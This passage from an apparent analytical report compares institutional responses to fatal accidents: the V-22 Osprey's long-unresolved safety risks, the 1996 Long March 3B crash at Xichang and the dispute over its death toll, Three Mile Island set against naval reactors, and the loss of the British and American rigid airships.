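| Class A average for all the service's aircraft, 2015–2024 | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Rank by Class A and B rate | Among the ten highest of 21 types in 9 of 10 years | Highest of 37 types in 5 of 9 years |

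Laird is right about the Marine version. GAO's ranking also supports him, because tenth-highest of 21 aircraft is close to the middle. But he gives no rate for the Air Force version, whose Class A accident rate was seven times the Air Force average. The Air Force flies its Ospreys on long special operations missions, often landing at dusty, unprepared sites. The airframes are similar, so the gap between the two services suggests that how they use the aircraft matters a great deal.

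The recent rise is less certain. At the earlier rates, the same amount of flying would have produced about 11 serious accidents. If accidents are independent, there would be 18 or more by chance about 3 percent of the time. That would normally be fairly good evidence of a real increase, but Congress requested the review because of a bad run of crashes, and a period chosen for that reason tends to look worse than average.

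Laird's objection does not address how long the known risks have gone unresolved. GAO found 28 unresolved risks specific to the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years. Seventeen of them had been open for between six and 14 years. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* reports that NAVAIR's own review found that seven of the 12 Class A accidents in the previous four years involved failed parts, and that the program office had already identified those risks.

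### Whether survival weakened the pressure to repair

The slow response to the clutch fault is the clearest case of delay. The program first recorded a hard engagement in 2010 and classed it as a serious risk. Engineers redesigned the clutch without fully understanding the fault, and hard engagements continued. NAVAIR waited until 2023, after the California crash, to order the replacement of every clutch with more than 800 hours of use.

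That rule seems to have worked. Dougherty and Walsh (2026) told Congress in *V-22 Program Update* that the fleet had since flown 127,000 hours without another hard engagement. Before the rule, Ospreys had 19 in roughly 700,000 hours. At that rate, 127,000 hours would produce three or four on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 30. An earlier limit might therefore have saved five Marines, though the link with wear became much easier to see after the number of slips jumped in 2022.

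The program was slow to deal with the gears too. According to WTOP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025), the manufacturing problem dated from 2006, but the program office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024, the month the fleet returned to the air. The Air Current found that NAVAIR had known about inclusions for over a decade but had not warned the units flying the aircraft.

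Familiarity may have made such risks easier to tolerate. Six of the Osprey's most serious open risks had already caused 74 incidents in flight, and 71 of those ended without catastrophe. NASA had a similar experience with foam strikes on the space shuttle. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had also recommended improvements to the Osprey, but NAVAIR found that nobody had a system for checking whether the improvements were made.

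The program's safety from cancellation can't fully explain why its catastrophic risks have gone unresolved for so long. Those risks are the oldest in the Navy's inventory, though other naval aircraft are just as safe from cancellation. Three services share the aircraft and disagree about what to fix first, and some repairs are difficult. Dougherty and Walsh also point out that the program has eliminated 29 safety risks over the past 20 years.

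Some of the remaining repairs will take until the 2030s. Since January 2026 the program has been installing gearboxes made from steel that the manufacturer melts three times to remove impurities. According to one internal assessment's estimate, this would cut failures caused by impurities by 85 percent but still leave the danger in the "serious" category. The Marine Corps expects its whole fleet to have the new gearboxes by January 2033, according to Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*. A redesigned clutch assembly is still in testing, with completion due in 2034, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAVAIR affirms Osprey safety* (2025). All five of GAO's recommendations were still open in July 2026.

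That month a Marine Osprey caught fire while taking off in Mesa, Arizona (Kime, 2026, *Marine Corps MV-22 Osprey suffers engine fire during Air Force training exercise*). Nine days later the Marine Corps accepted its last new Osprey, and it plans to keep flying Ospreys until 2055.

The Pentagon had more power over the program in 2001, when it could withhold full production until engineers fixed the aircraft. By 2023 it had already bought most of the fleet, and its main remaining sanction was to ground aircraft that its own forces needed. A Marine official told Congress that the first flight restrictions had hampered about three quarters of the Corps' assault support. This helps explain why 20 deaths led to a grounding of only three months, whereas the December 2000 crash had stopped flights for 17 months. The Navy could still supply aircraft carriers with its old C-2 cargo planes while its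 Ospreys were restricted, but the Marines had already retired their CH-46 helicopters.

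## The 1996 Long March 3B crash at Xichang

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed beside a village. Unlike the service members and company staff who died in Ospreys, some of the people it killed probably had no part in the program. The crash is one of the most poorly documented of these accidents, because the Chinese government controlled most of what outsiders could learn about the victims.

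China's rocket program was strategic well before the accident. According to *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology of the dispute that followed the crash, the Long March rockets grew out of long-range ballistic missiles, and the army controlled satellite launches.

### The flight and the fault

The Long March 3B was the largest launcher China had built, and this was its first flight. It carried Intelsat 708, a communications satellite that the American company Loral had made for the international consortium Intelsat. Western satellite owners had been looking for launchers since NASA stopped carrying commercial satellites after the Challenger accident. Smithsonian magazine's *Disaster at Xichang* gives the reported price as $56 million, about half that of a European Ariane rocket.

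The rocket took off at 3:01 a.m. from the Xichang launch center, in a mountain valley in Sichuan province. It tipped over before it cleared the tower, flew down the valley almost horizontally and hit a hillside near the center's main gate after 22 seconds, with most of its propellant still aboard. The House Select Committee that investigated American companies' dealings with China estimated that the explosion equaled 20 to 55 tons of TNT.

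The fault was in the inertial platform, the part of the guidance system a rocket uses to determine which way it is pointing. Motors hold the platform steady while the rocket turns around it. A bad joint between gold and aluminum parts in a power module cut off the current to one of these motors, so the platform moved and the rocket steered by a false reference.

Controllers normally destroy a rocket that goes off course. In *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, Chen explains that rockets launched from Xichang could not blow themselves up in the first 15 seconds, a rule meant to protect the launch site. That left about seven seconds before the crash to send a command, and it is still unclear why nobody did. Under the same rule, a rocket that failed early would come down whole and full of fuel.

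### How many people died

China Great Wall, the state company that sold the launches, first confirmed four deaths and 52 injuries, according to Flight International. The company later raised the count to six dead and 57 injured. The official news agency, Xinhua, published the same figures on March 2 and said the crash had damaged more than 80 houses.

At least two of the dead were rocket engineers. A Communist Party official named them publicly in 2012, according to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*. If the official total of six is right, at most four of the dead were bystanders. One of the rocket's designers told Chinese state television in 2003 that he had heard of two or three dead villagers.

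The best-known higher figure is 100 deaths, which the House Select Committee attributed to "other accounts". The notes to its *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999) trace the figure to a single article in The Times of London. Lamb (2019), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, writes that more than a hundred villagers "had been killed or injured". That is a much weaker claim, since the official count of dead and injured is already 63.

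Foreigners' accounts raised other suspicions about the death toll. Bruce Campbell, an American safety specialist, told Smithsonian magazine that dozens and perhaps hundreds of people had gathered at the main gate on the night of the launch. The rocket crashed right beside the gate. An American engineer wrote in his diary that every house in the nearby village was flattened for several hundred meters. Unnamed witnesses described trucks carrying what looked like covered bodies. Israeli television broadcast a smuggled video of the ruins, and the engineer who shot it said the toll appeared much higher than six, according to the Associated Press' *Failed Chinese Rocket 'Erased' Nearby Village*. Smithsonian magazine concluded that villagers' deaths could "easily have run into the hundreds".

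None of this evidence is a count of the dead. Campbell saw the crowd hours before the launch and saw no bodies afterwards. The video is good evidence of damage to buildings but not of how many people were inside them.

Chen argues that hundreds of deaths are very unlikely. By his estimate, the largest nearby village, Mayelin, had at most 500 to 1,000 residents in 1996. Losing 500 people would have killed at least half the village, but it had 1,600 registered residents by 2010. Farmers told reporters that residents had been evacuated before launches since 1984. Debris from another Long March had killed six people in January 1995, which gave the authorities more reason to enforce the evacuations. According to Chinese witnesses, the trucks carried boxes of documents from a damaged office building. Within hours of the crash, an officer told people in the control center that either "seven" or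 "several" people had died, two words that sound alike in Chinese.

These arguments are strong against a toll of 500 but much weaker against one of 30. The evacuation was lax. Four engineers were still in a building about 200 meters from the impact, and several hotel workers left only because Loral's managers insisted. Chen also treats the lack of contrary evidence on the Chinese internet as a sign that few people died, but this is weak evidence because China censors its internet. His point about Mayelin, which he places about a kilometer from the crash, has little bearing on homes closer to the gate. An explosion equivalent to 55 tons of TNT would normally break windows at a kilometer but not flatten houses, so the leveled homes were probably much nearer. Six deaths is a reasonable minimum, dozens are possible, and the evidence does not support any particular higher number.

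### What the authorities controlled

State television showed the launch live until the authorities cut the transmission as the rocket began to fall. Xinhua reported the failure that day without mentioning casualties and published the toll two weeks later. Officials kept Loral and Intelsat staff out of the debris field for about 12 hours. The House Select Committee recorded three explanations for the delay: making the site safe, searching for the satellite's encryption devices, and removing bodies. Poisonous propellant was a real danger, but officials could have had more than one of these reasons.

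The launch center and the local government gave the victims temporary housing and relief money, but were slow to release information about the crash. Chinese media published no detailed witness account until 2003, and the accounts since then have come mostly from engineers, journalists and soldiers, not from families who lost relatives. A 2003 television documentary did mention the dead villagers, contrary to Smithsonian magazine's claim that the state press never has, but no list of their names has been published.

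Probe International's *Catastrophic failure* (2024) describes how the news blackout and the low official death toll encouraged theories of a cover-up. The government had given foreigners little reason to believe its figure, even if it was accurate.

Secrecy may have kept the crash from becoming a focusing event in China, because officials knew of the deaths within hours but the public did not learn of them for two weeks. The case shows that an authoritarian government was willing to resume a strategic program after it had killed bystanders. It does not show that the Chinese public accepted those deaths, since most people had little chance to learn about them or object, or what the government would have done after hundreds of confirmed deaths.

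There is also little sign that the deaths lengthened the pause. Xinhua said the launch center would be ready for normal operation by early March. The rocket's 18-month pause was slightly shorter than Apollo's. The documented reasons for it were that engineers had to fix the guidance system and customers no longer trusted the rocket.

### The insurers' demands

Those customers were mostly foreign, so the Chinese government could not order them to come back. Intelsat ended its contract in March 1996 and moved its two remaining Chinese launches to Ariane. The House Select Committee obtained Intelsat documents that cited an "unreasonable and unacceptably high technical and safety risk".

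Insurers had even more influence. Intelsat had insured the lost satellite for $204.7 million, and according to one broker, insurers had already paid almost $500 million in claims on Chinese launch failures. French underwriters called the next Long March 3B launch "not insurable". Insurers also threatened to withdraw from the next launch of an older model, the Long March 3, unless outside experts reviewed the Chinese investigation.

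In April, China Great Wall asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to lead a review panel of Western engineers. By then Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in another part of the inertial platform. The panel was skeptical, according to the House Select Committee's *Technical Aspects of Technology Transfer During the Loral Failure Investigation*, because a simulation of the broken wire matched the flight data for only about the first six seconds. In the real flight, the platform had swung back and forth three times in 22 seconds. The Chinese team suggested that the broken ends of the wire had touched and separated three times.

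The panel's report in May recommended testing two other possible causes. About ten days after receiving the report, Chinese engineers began testing the one that turned out to be correct. In April 1997 they presented 44 corrective actions, including discarding the remaining power modules from the faulty batch. The Long March 3B flew again that August, carrying a Loral satellite.

Loral denied that its engineers' advice led to any of the improvements. The Chinese chronology in The Space Review also suggests that the true cause was already among four candidates by the end of March. But the Chinese team had told the panel in Beijing that it had ruled this cause out. The timing therefore supports the Pentagon's view that the panel "very likely" led the team to it. Without the insurers, China might have repaired the wrong part and flown again. A sponsor can settle on the wrong cause if nobody outside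 the program can question it.

The insurers cared mainly about whether the next rocket would work. They asked for a full explanation of the failure, better quality control and a demonstration flight. The review panel said it was "very concerned" about safety at the launch site but left the remedies to China and its individual customers. Financial pressure produced a more reliable rocket, which indirectly made the villagers safer.

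### The scandal in Washington

The panel had sent its report to China without an American export license. A Pentagon analyst learned of this from an article in Space News, and in May 1996 the State Department told Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker with engineers on the panel, to stop.

The affair became a political scandal in April 1998, when the New York Times revealed that a grand jury was investigating the companies, in a series that won a 1999 Pulitzer Prize. The House then created a select committee, usually called the Cox Committee after its chairman, Representative Christopher Cox. The committee worried mainly that advice on fixing a rocket could also make Chinese missiles more reliable, and it mentioned the dead villagers only in passing.

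American agencies disagreed about how much harm the panel's report had done. The CIA saw no proliferation concern in it, but considered only ballistic missiles. A Defense Department office found "a serious export control violation" and expected China's missiles to become more reliable. In 1998 an interagency team thought China was unlikely to use the rocket's guidance system in future long-range missiles. The team worried more that Chinese engineers had learned how Western companies diagnose failures. In an official rebuttal republished by FAS (1999), an American research group, China rejected the Cox Committee's conclusions and pointed out that America's Titan 4 rocket had just failed three times in a row.

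Before the committee finished, Congress passed a 1998 law that moved the licensing of satellite exports from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which treated satellites as military goods. The change took effect on March 15, 1999. Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing agreed to pay $32 million in penalties in early 2003.

By October 2003, China had not made a commercial launch since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service. Stricter American export licensing was probably a major cause, because much of China's foreign business involved American-built satellites. But Intelsat had left before the licensing rules changed, and from September 2001 separate American sanctions over missile proliferation banned all satellite exports to China.

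### A growing program and its neighbors

Losing foreign customers hurt China's launch business far more than its space program. The government had its own satellites to launch and would not have wanted to depend on foreign rockets for the military ones. China reported 27 consecutive successful launches from October 1996 through 2002. The Long March 3B and its improved version had flown 117 times by July 2026, including launches for Nigeria and Indonesia. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) warns that China is closing the gap with the United States in space.

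Foreign insurers may also have less influence after a future accident. In March 2025, Chinese insurers and reinsurers, guided by regulators, formed a pool to cover commercial space launches. In its first year, the pool provided more than 10 billion yuan ($1.47 billion) of coverage for 25 private launches, according to Caixin Global's *China's Space Insurance Consortium Covers Over $1.4 Billion in Private Launch Risks* (2026). The pool can still demand a better investigation, but it may find it harder to insist on foreign reviewers because it is domestic and works with the government.

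The authorities did change how they protected people near Xichang. They moved one village, Bayi, to a site eight kilometers from the launch pad. Chen reports that since 1998 the launch center has asked everyone within 2.5 kilometers to leave before a launch, and people between 2.5 and 6 kilometers away to gather in open places such as school playgrounds. Some residents, mostly elderly, still refused to leave their homes years later.

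The evacuation zones are for accidents near the pad. Xichang is far from the sea, so even after a successful launch, the boosters and first stage fall on land, sometimes near villages well beyond those zones. China has kept using the site anyway, and a rocket took off from there as recently as November 26, 2026.

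## Civilian and naval reactors after Three Mile Island

After the 1996 crash, China's Long March rockets lost foreign customers but kept the government's business. American nuclear power offers a closer comparison of commercial and state customers. In 1979, electric utilities ran about 70 power reactors, and the US Navy's propulsion program ran more than twice as many. Most reactors in both fleets were pressurized water reactors, which cool the core with water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. After the accident at Three Mile Island that March, utilities ordered no reactors for more than two decades, while the Navy kept building them.

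### A stuck valve and a false alarm

Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two pressurized water reactors. The second, Unit 2, was almost new, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let off steam but stuck open when it should have closed.

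The operators did not know the valve was open. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, explains that the control room instruments indicated it was closed. No gauge measured the water level over the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, which stayed high even as the core lost water. Because the pressurizer seemed about to overfill, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level fell below the top of the core, which overheated and partly melted.

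Little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the site boundary was under 100 millirem, less than the natural dose there in a year. The Kemeny Commission, the president's inquiry, judged that the accident's main health effect was mental distress.

Some of that distress came from NRC officials' mistaken fear that hydrogen at the top of the reactor vessel would explode. Walker's *Three Mile Island*, a history of the crisis, recounts that the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said people within 20 miles might have to leave, and that his comments about the hydrogen set off a burst of panic. By Sunday, April 1, experts had established that the vessel contained no free oxygen, so the hydrogen could not burn. One industry expert complained that the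 NRC had failed to meet the standards of "sophomore-level nuclear engineering".

### The licensing pause and the new requirements

The government paused the licensing of new reactors but did not close the existing fleet. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, regulators issued four full-power operating licenses in 1978, none in 1979, two in 1980 and four in 1981. Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, did not restart until 1985.

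After Three Mile Island, the NRC required more reliable relief valves, better instruments and stronger backup water systems. It overhauled operator training and staffing, and placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Plants had to report significant events immediately and practice emergency plans with state and local agencies. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its own safety.

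### The collapse in orders came first

New orders for American nuclear reactors had nearly ceased by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, according to Energy Information Administration data, although the accident is often said to have stopped American nuclear power.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
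| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. At the end of 1978, they still had 125 reactors on order or under construction. By 2003 they had cancelled 71 of these, completed 51 and left three unfinished. The working fleet grew from 69 reactors in 1979 to 112 in 1990, and its output more than doubled. The industry stopped planning new plants, but a decade after the accident it was still opening reactors ordered before it.

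Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. An earlier, longer version of their analysis, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), explains the method. They dated each project from its construction permit, cross-checked two lists of cancellations, and compared the timing with trends in electricity demand, spare capacity and interest rates. They concluded that these and other pressures together affected new orders more than the accident did, but accepted that nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

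Slower growth in demand was probably the most important pressure. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), reports that demand grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6 percent from 1973 to 1982. Reactors that received construction permits between 1971 and 1974 took about ten years to build. Over ten years, the two rates multiply demand by very different amounts:

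1.071¹⁰ ≈ 1.99

1.026¹⁰ ≈ 1.29

A utility that had planned to double its supply therefore needed to increase it by less than a third. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a federal report that called the fall in demand in 1974 "entirely unexpected". Utilities normally aim for capacity 15 to 20 percent above peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman found that the margin was between 27 and 41 percent in every year from 1974 to 1984.

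Utilities also found it harder to raise money. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, a heavy burden for a company that had to borrow for a decade before selling any power. The share of utilities with one of the two best credit ratings fell from almost 80 percent in the early 1970s to less than a quarter by the early 1980s.

People in the industry could see much of this at the time. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 1980 that the decline had begun several years before Three Mile Island, mainly because higher fuel prices had slowed the growth in electricity use. He had reason to play down the effect of his own agency's rules, but the record of reactor orders supports his account. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) listed slower demand, difficult financing, slow regulation, construction problems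 and doubts about the future of nuclear power among the main reasons for the cancellations and delays.

### Did the new rules do the decisive damage?

The opposing view is that the rules and fears that followed the accident ruined nuclear power. Soon afterwards, an essay in The New York Review of Books argued that safety requirements would become stricter and that the accident had "pushed nuclear power beyond the brink of economic acceptability". Poberejsky and Gex (2024) conclude that the accident halted the growth of the fleet and stifled innovation. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. Any such estimate depends on how fast the fleet would have grown without the accident, and the orders placed from 1975 to 1978 suggest very slow growth.

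The 40 percent figure does not refute this view, however. It shows that the accident did not start the cancellations, but not what caused the other 60 percent. A better test is whether utilities cancelled a larger share of their unfinished reactors from 1979 on. From 1975 to 1978, they cancelled 37 of the 179 reactors that were unfinished at the start or ordered during the period, or about 21 percent. From 1979 to 1982, they cancelled 48 of 125, or 38 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have cancelled about 26, roughly 22 fewer than they did.

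Some of those 22 were probably due to the accident, but interest rates were very high and oil prices jumped again at the same time. The calculation also excludes orders that utilities might have placed in later years. The extra cancellations are still fewer than the 37 in the four years before the accident.

Plant costs also more than doubled before the accident, then rose by about 70 percent afterwards. The OTA study used estimates by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who removed interest and inflation to compare plants from different years. In 1982 dollars, a typical plant completed in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity, and one completed in 1978 cost $1,020. The median for plants due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725.

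Regulation caused much of the earlier increase too. Stricter quality control had already made some steel supports two or three times as expensive as those in ordinary buildings, and new earthquake rules required more elaborate pipe restraints. The evidence that regulation hurt the industry is therefore stronger than the evidence that Three Mile Island did. But regulation can't be the only cause of high costs, because plants under the same federal rules had very different costs. The OTA study projected that the Shoreham plant on Long Island would cost about four times as much per kilowatt as the McGuire plant in North Carolina. Utilities that had built reactors before did so more cheaply, and labor cost more in the Northeast.

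Construction times give more support to the opposing view. Reactors with permits from the late 1960s took between five and nearly seven years to build, while the next group took ten. Koomey and Hultman suggest that plants begun in 1973 and 1974 may have been far enough along when the new rules arrived to need expensive changes. Coal plants took about five years to build throughout the same period.

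The accident also showed investors and owners that a reactor could become useless within hours and leave a cleanup bill of more than $1 billion. According to the OTA study, even an accident at another company's plant could bring new rules and costly changes. At Shoreham, local officials refused to take part in the evacuation planning that federal rules required after Three Mile Island. The plant got its full-power license in 1989 but shut down two months later and never restarted.

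The accident probably deepened and prolonged an existing collapse. Utilities could give up on new reactors because they had a substitute in coal. For 1988 to 1991, they planned about 43 gigawatts of new coal capacity and only 11 of nuclear. Many already had too much capacity and could build nothing, which was even cheaper. Utilities could also pass on the losses from abandoned plants, most of which fell on customers and taxpayers, according to *Nuclear plant cancellations*, a 1983 article in the journal *Energy*.

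### Rickover before Congress

On May 24, 1979, eight weeks after the accident, Admiral Hyman Rickover explained to a House subcommittee how he ran the Navy's reactors. *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979) listed 127 nuclear-powered ships in operation, 115 of them submarines. Congress had authorized 30 more submarines, and shipyards were building another aircraft carrier and another cruiser. The first Trident missile submarine, the USS Ohio, joined the fleet in 1981, and the Navy had 18 of that class by 1997.

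Rickover declined to judge Three Mile Island before all the facts were known, but he described his own methods at length. He wanted one person to be responsible for the whole program, so he held positions in both the Navy and the civilian energy department. He thought that if separate offices handled research, construction, training and repair, nobody was responsible. His office approved designs, operating manuals and training courses, and the engineers who designed a plant helped decide what its operators needed to know.

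Rickover designed his plants for the worst credible conditions. They had large safety margins and simple controls, and could withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by the crew. Engineers tested each design in a prototype on land. Rickover refused to thin the radiation shielding even though others pressed him to make ships lighter. Removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would have cut its weight by only 2 percent but increased the crew's radiation exposure tenfold.

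New operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. They studied theory for six months, then learned to run a working reactor on land, including in simulated emergencies. At sea they had to qualify again and continued emergency drills. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who applied. In a letter that June, Hendrie (1979) told him the section on training was "most interesting and helpful".

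Rickover attributed the Navy's safety to all of these measures together and warned against copying just one. He was defending his own program, and when he claimed it had never had a reactor accident, he evidently meant only that no naval reactor had itself failed in a way that damaged its core or released significant radiation. The Thresher had sunk after its reactor shut down, and the Scorpion had also sunk with its reactor aboard.

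The Navy's record looked very good in 1979. Its ships had accumulated more than 1,800 reactor-years, meaning years of operation added up across all reactors. The civilian fleet had about 540 when Unit 2 melted, going by the number of licensed reactors each year. At one such accident per 540 reactor-years, the Navy would have expected about three, and the chance of having none would have been:

e^(−1,800/540) ≈ 0.04

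But a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. From 1979 to 2003, the civilian fleet added roughly 2,500 reactor-years without another accident as serious as Three Mile Island, which was longer than the Navy's comparable record in 1979. The new requirements probably helped. The later record also shows that civilian owners could run reactors safely for a long time, even if they no longer wanted to order new ones.

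The civilian and naval systems also overlapped. Rickover was responsible for Shippingport, the first American commercial nuclear power station, which ran until 1982. The NRC independently reviewed the safety of naval ships. In *An Assessment of the GPU Nuclear Corporation Organization and Senior Management*, Rickover later examined the company that wanted to restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island.

### The limits of the comparison

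The two programs shared a country and a reactor type, but strategic status was only one of many differences between them.

| Difference | Civilian reactors | Naval reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in 1979 | Partial meltdown | None |
| Size | About 880 megawatts of electricity at Unit 2 | Much smaller |
| Customer | Many utilities, each free to stop buying | The Navy, with money from Congress |
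| Need for profit | Investors and customers had to cover the cost | None |
| Demand around 1979 | Growing much more slowly than expected | 30 more submarines authorized |
| Substitute | Coal, or no new plant | None that could stay hidden underwater for months |
| Public involvement | Licensing hearings, state regulators and local officials | Secret designs and no local licensing hearings |

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the Navy had no accident in 1979. The comparison therefore cannot show how the Navy would have responded to a meltdown, especially one in a harbor near a city. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, so the civilian side does not show how an industry responds to deaths. The Navy's response to the loss of the Thresher is better evidence on both points, although that accident happened far out at sea and killed only people aboard.

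Strategic status is also hard to separate from the other differences between civilian and naval reactors. Congress paid for naval reactors without expecting a profit because it thought the country needed nuclear submarines, and the Navy could keep the designs secret for the same reason. Rickover pointed out that a ship, unlike a power station, has no grid to take over if its reactor stops. Security framing and the lack of a substitute are both reasons to expect the Navy to continue, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

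The Navy continued to get money for more pressurized water reactors after 1979, which makes it less likely that fear of reactors was enough on its own to stop a program. Fear mattered most where customers already had reasons to stop buying reactors and local opponents could cause delays.

### The return of Unit 1

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island also closed for economic reasons. According to Physics Today, it supplied more than 800,000 homes for decades but shut down on September 20, 2019, although its license ran until 2034. The magazine attributes the closure of American nuclear plants in general partly to cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand.

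Electricity demand is rising again, largely because of data centers. Constellation Energy, which owns Unit 1, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it to supply Microsoft. It is one of three closed American plants that owners are trying to revive. No commercial reactor anywhere is known to have produced electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to The Express' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026).

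The federal government is helping with the restart. In June 2026, regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). World Nuclear News also reported that in September, the NRC and an Energy Department financing office found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact. Constellation aims to produce power again before the end of 2027, according to Acharya's *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (2026). Unit 2 remains permanently closed, with 99 percent of its fuel removed.

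## Programs that did end after accidents: airships, the SL-1 reactor and Concorde

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, so the accident there finished a decline that was already under way. The programs that ended after fatal accidents may also have been in decline beforehand. Airships provide the most cases, because Britain, the United States and Germany all gave up large ones within a decade.

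All three countries built rigid airships, which had a metal frame under a fabric skin and floated on gas held in separate bags inside. The gas was either flammable hydrogen or nonflammable helium, which came almost entirely from the United States.

### R101 and the scrapping of R100

In 1924 the British government began a scheme to link Britain with India and Canada by airship. Government engineers built the R101, and a private company built the R100 with public money. On October 5, 1930, the R101 crashed near Beauvais in France on a proving flight to Karachi and caught fire. According to Davison's *The R.101 story* (2015), 48 of the 54 people aboard died, including the air minister, Lord Thomson. Sir John Simon's inquiry concluded, according to The Spectator's *The 'R101' Report* (1931), that a forward gasbag had suddenly lost gas while a strong downward air current was pushing on the ship.

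The crash did not end the program by itself. In May 1931, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald told Parliament that airships had "neither proved a failure nor achieved an assured success". His plan, recorded in Hansard's *Statement by the Prime Minister*, was to build no new airships but to repair the R100 and fly it for experiments, at a cost of up to £140,000 a year. A committee on government spending had advised scrapping everything except a small information office, which would cost about £20,000. MacDonald rejected this as short-sighted, and Simon and a former air minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, supported him.

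Four months later, Britain was in a financial crisis and MacDonald led a new government. He adopted the cheapest plan, which saved £110,000 a year, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1931). That was less than 0.2 percent of the £70 million in savings the government was seeking. The R100 had cost £363,000 and flown to Canada and back, but by November the government had sold it for scrap, an air minister confirmed in Hansard (1931).

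The following March, members of Parliament argued about what had ended the program. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Airship Development*, Wellwood Johnston said that neither the disaster nor the need to save money would have done so much damage alone. Another member, Mr. Wells, doubted the financial reason because, he said, the R100 could have sat in its shed for years without harm. He suspected "the deliberate destruction of a national asset" to stop future governments from trying again. Wells was defending his own constituency, where the airship works had employed 860 people before the crash and now employed 71.

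Johnston was right that the disaster alone was not enough to end the program, since the government kept the R100 afterwards. He was less convincing about the economy, because a government that was cutting teachers' pay might well have cancelled an expensive airship scheme even if the R101 had reached India. The R101 was also performing badly. Hoare told Parliament that it could carry only about 35 tons, rather than the 60 or so its designers had expected, partly because of changes made for safety.

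The crash also killed many of the people who would have argued for the program. MacDonald said that nearly all the government's leading airship experts had died aboard the R101. The Apollo and shuttle accidents killed crews, but those programs' managers and engineers were on the ground and could plan the recovery.

No airplane could yet do what the R101 was supposed to do. Wells pointed out that only airships could cross the Atlantic safely by air. But people could still travel by ship, and the subsidized Imperial Airways was already flying passengers between Cairo and Karachi. Britain gave up only the prospect of a faster journey, which is much easier than giving up a service people already rely on.

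### Akron and Macon

The US Navy's rigid airships are the hardest test of the claim that military value protects a program. The program ended even though senior admirals supported it and the airships had a role in national defense.

The Akron and its sister ship, the Macon, were flying aircraft carriers. Each was 785 feet long, could travel at least 8,000 nautical miles without refueling and could carry five small airplanes, which it launched and recovered in flight. The Navy wanted them to search the ocean for enemy fleets.

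Shortly after midnight on April 4, 1933, the Akron flew into a violent storm off New Jersey. A downdraft carried it toward the sea, and it hit the water tail first. Three of the 76 people aboard survived, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Akron (ZRS-4)*. The dead included Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation and the airships' most powerful supporter.

Congress held its own inquiry. The Joint Committee to Investigate Dirigible Disasters (1934), which counted one more death, blamed the decision to fly into the storm. It found that the ship had probably flown about 300 feet lower than its altimeter showed, and that the Navy had left the life belts ashore. The committee also listed earlier disasters. The Navy's Shenandoah had broken up in 1925, killing 14 people, and the R38, which Britain was about to deliver to the United States, had broken up in 1921,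 killing 44. Members openly asked whether the government should keep spending money on airships after spending about $40 million in a decade.

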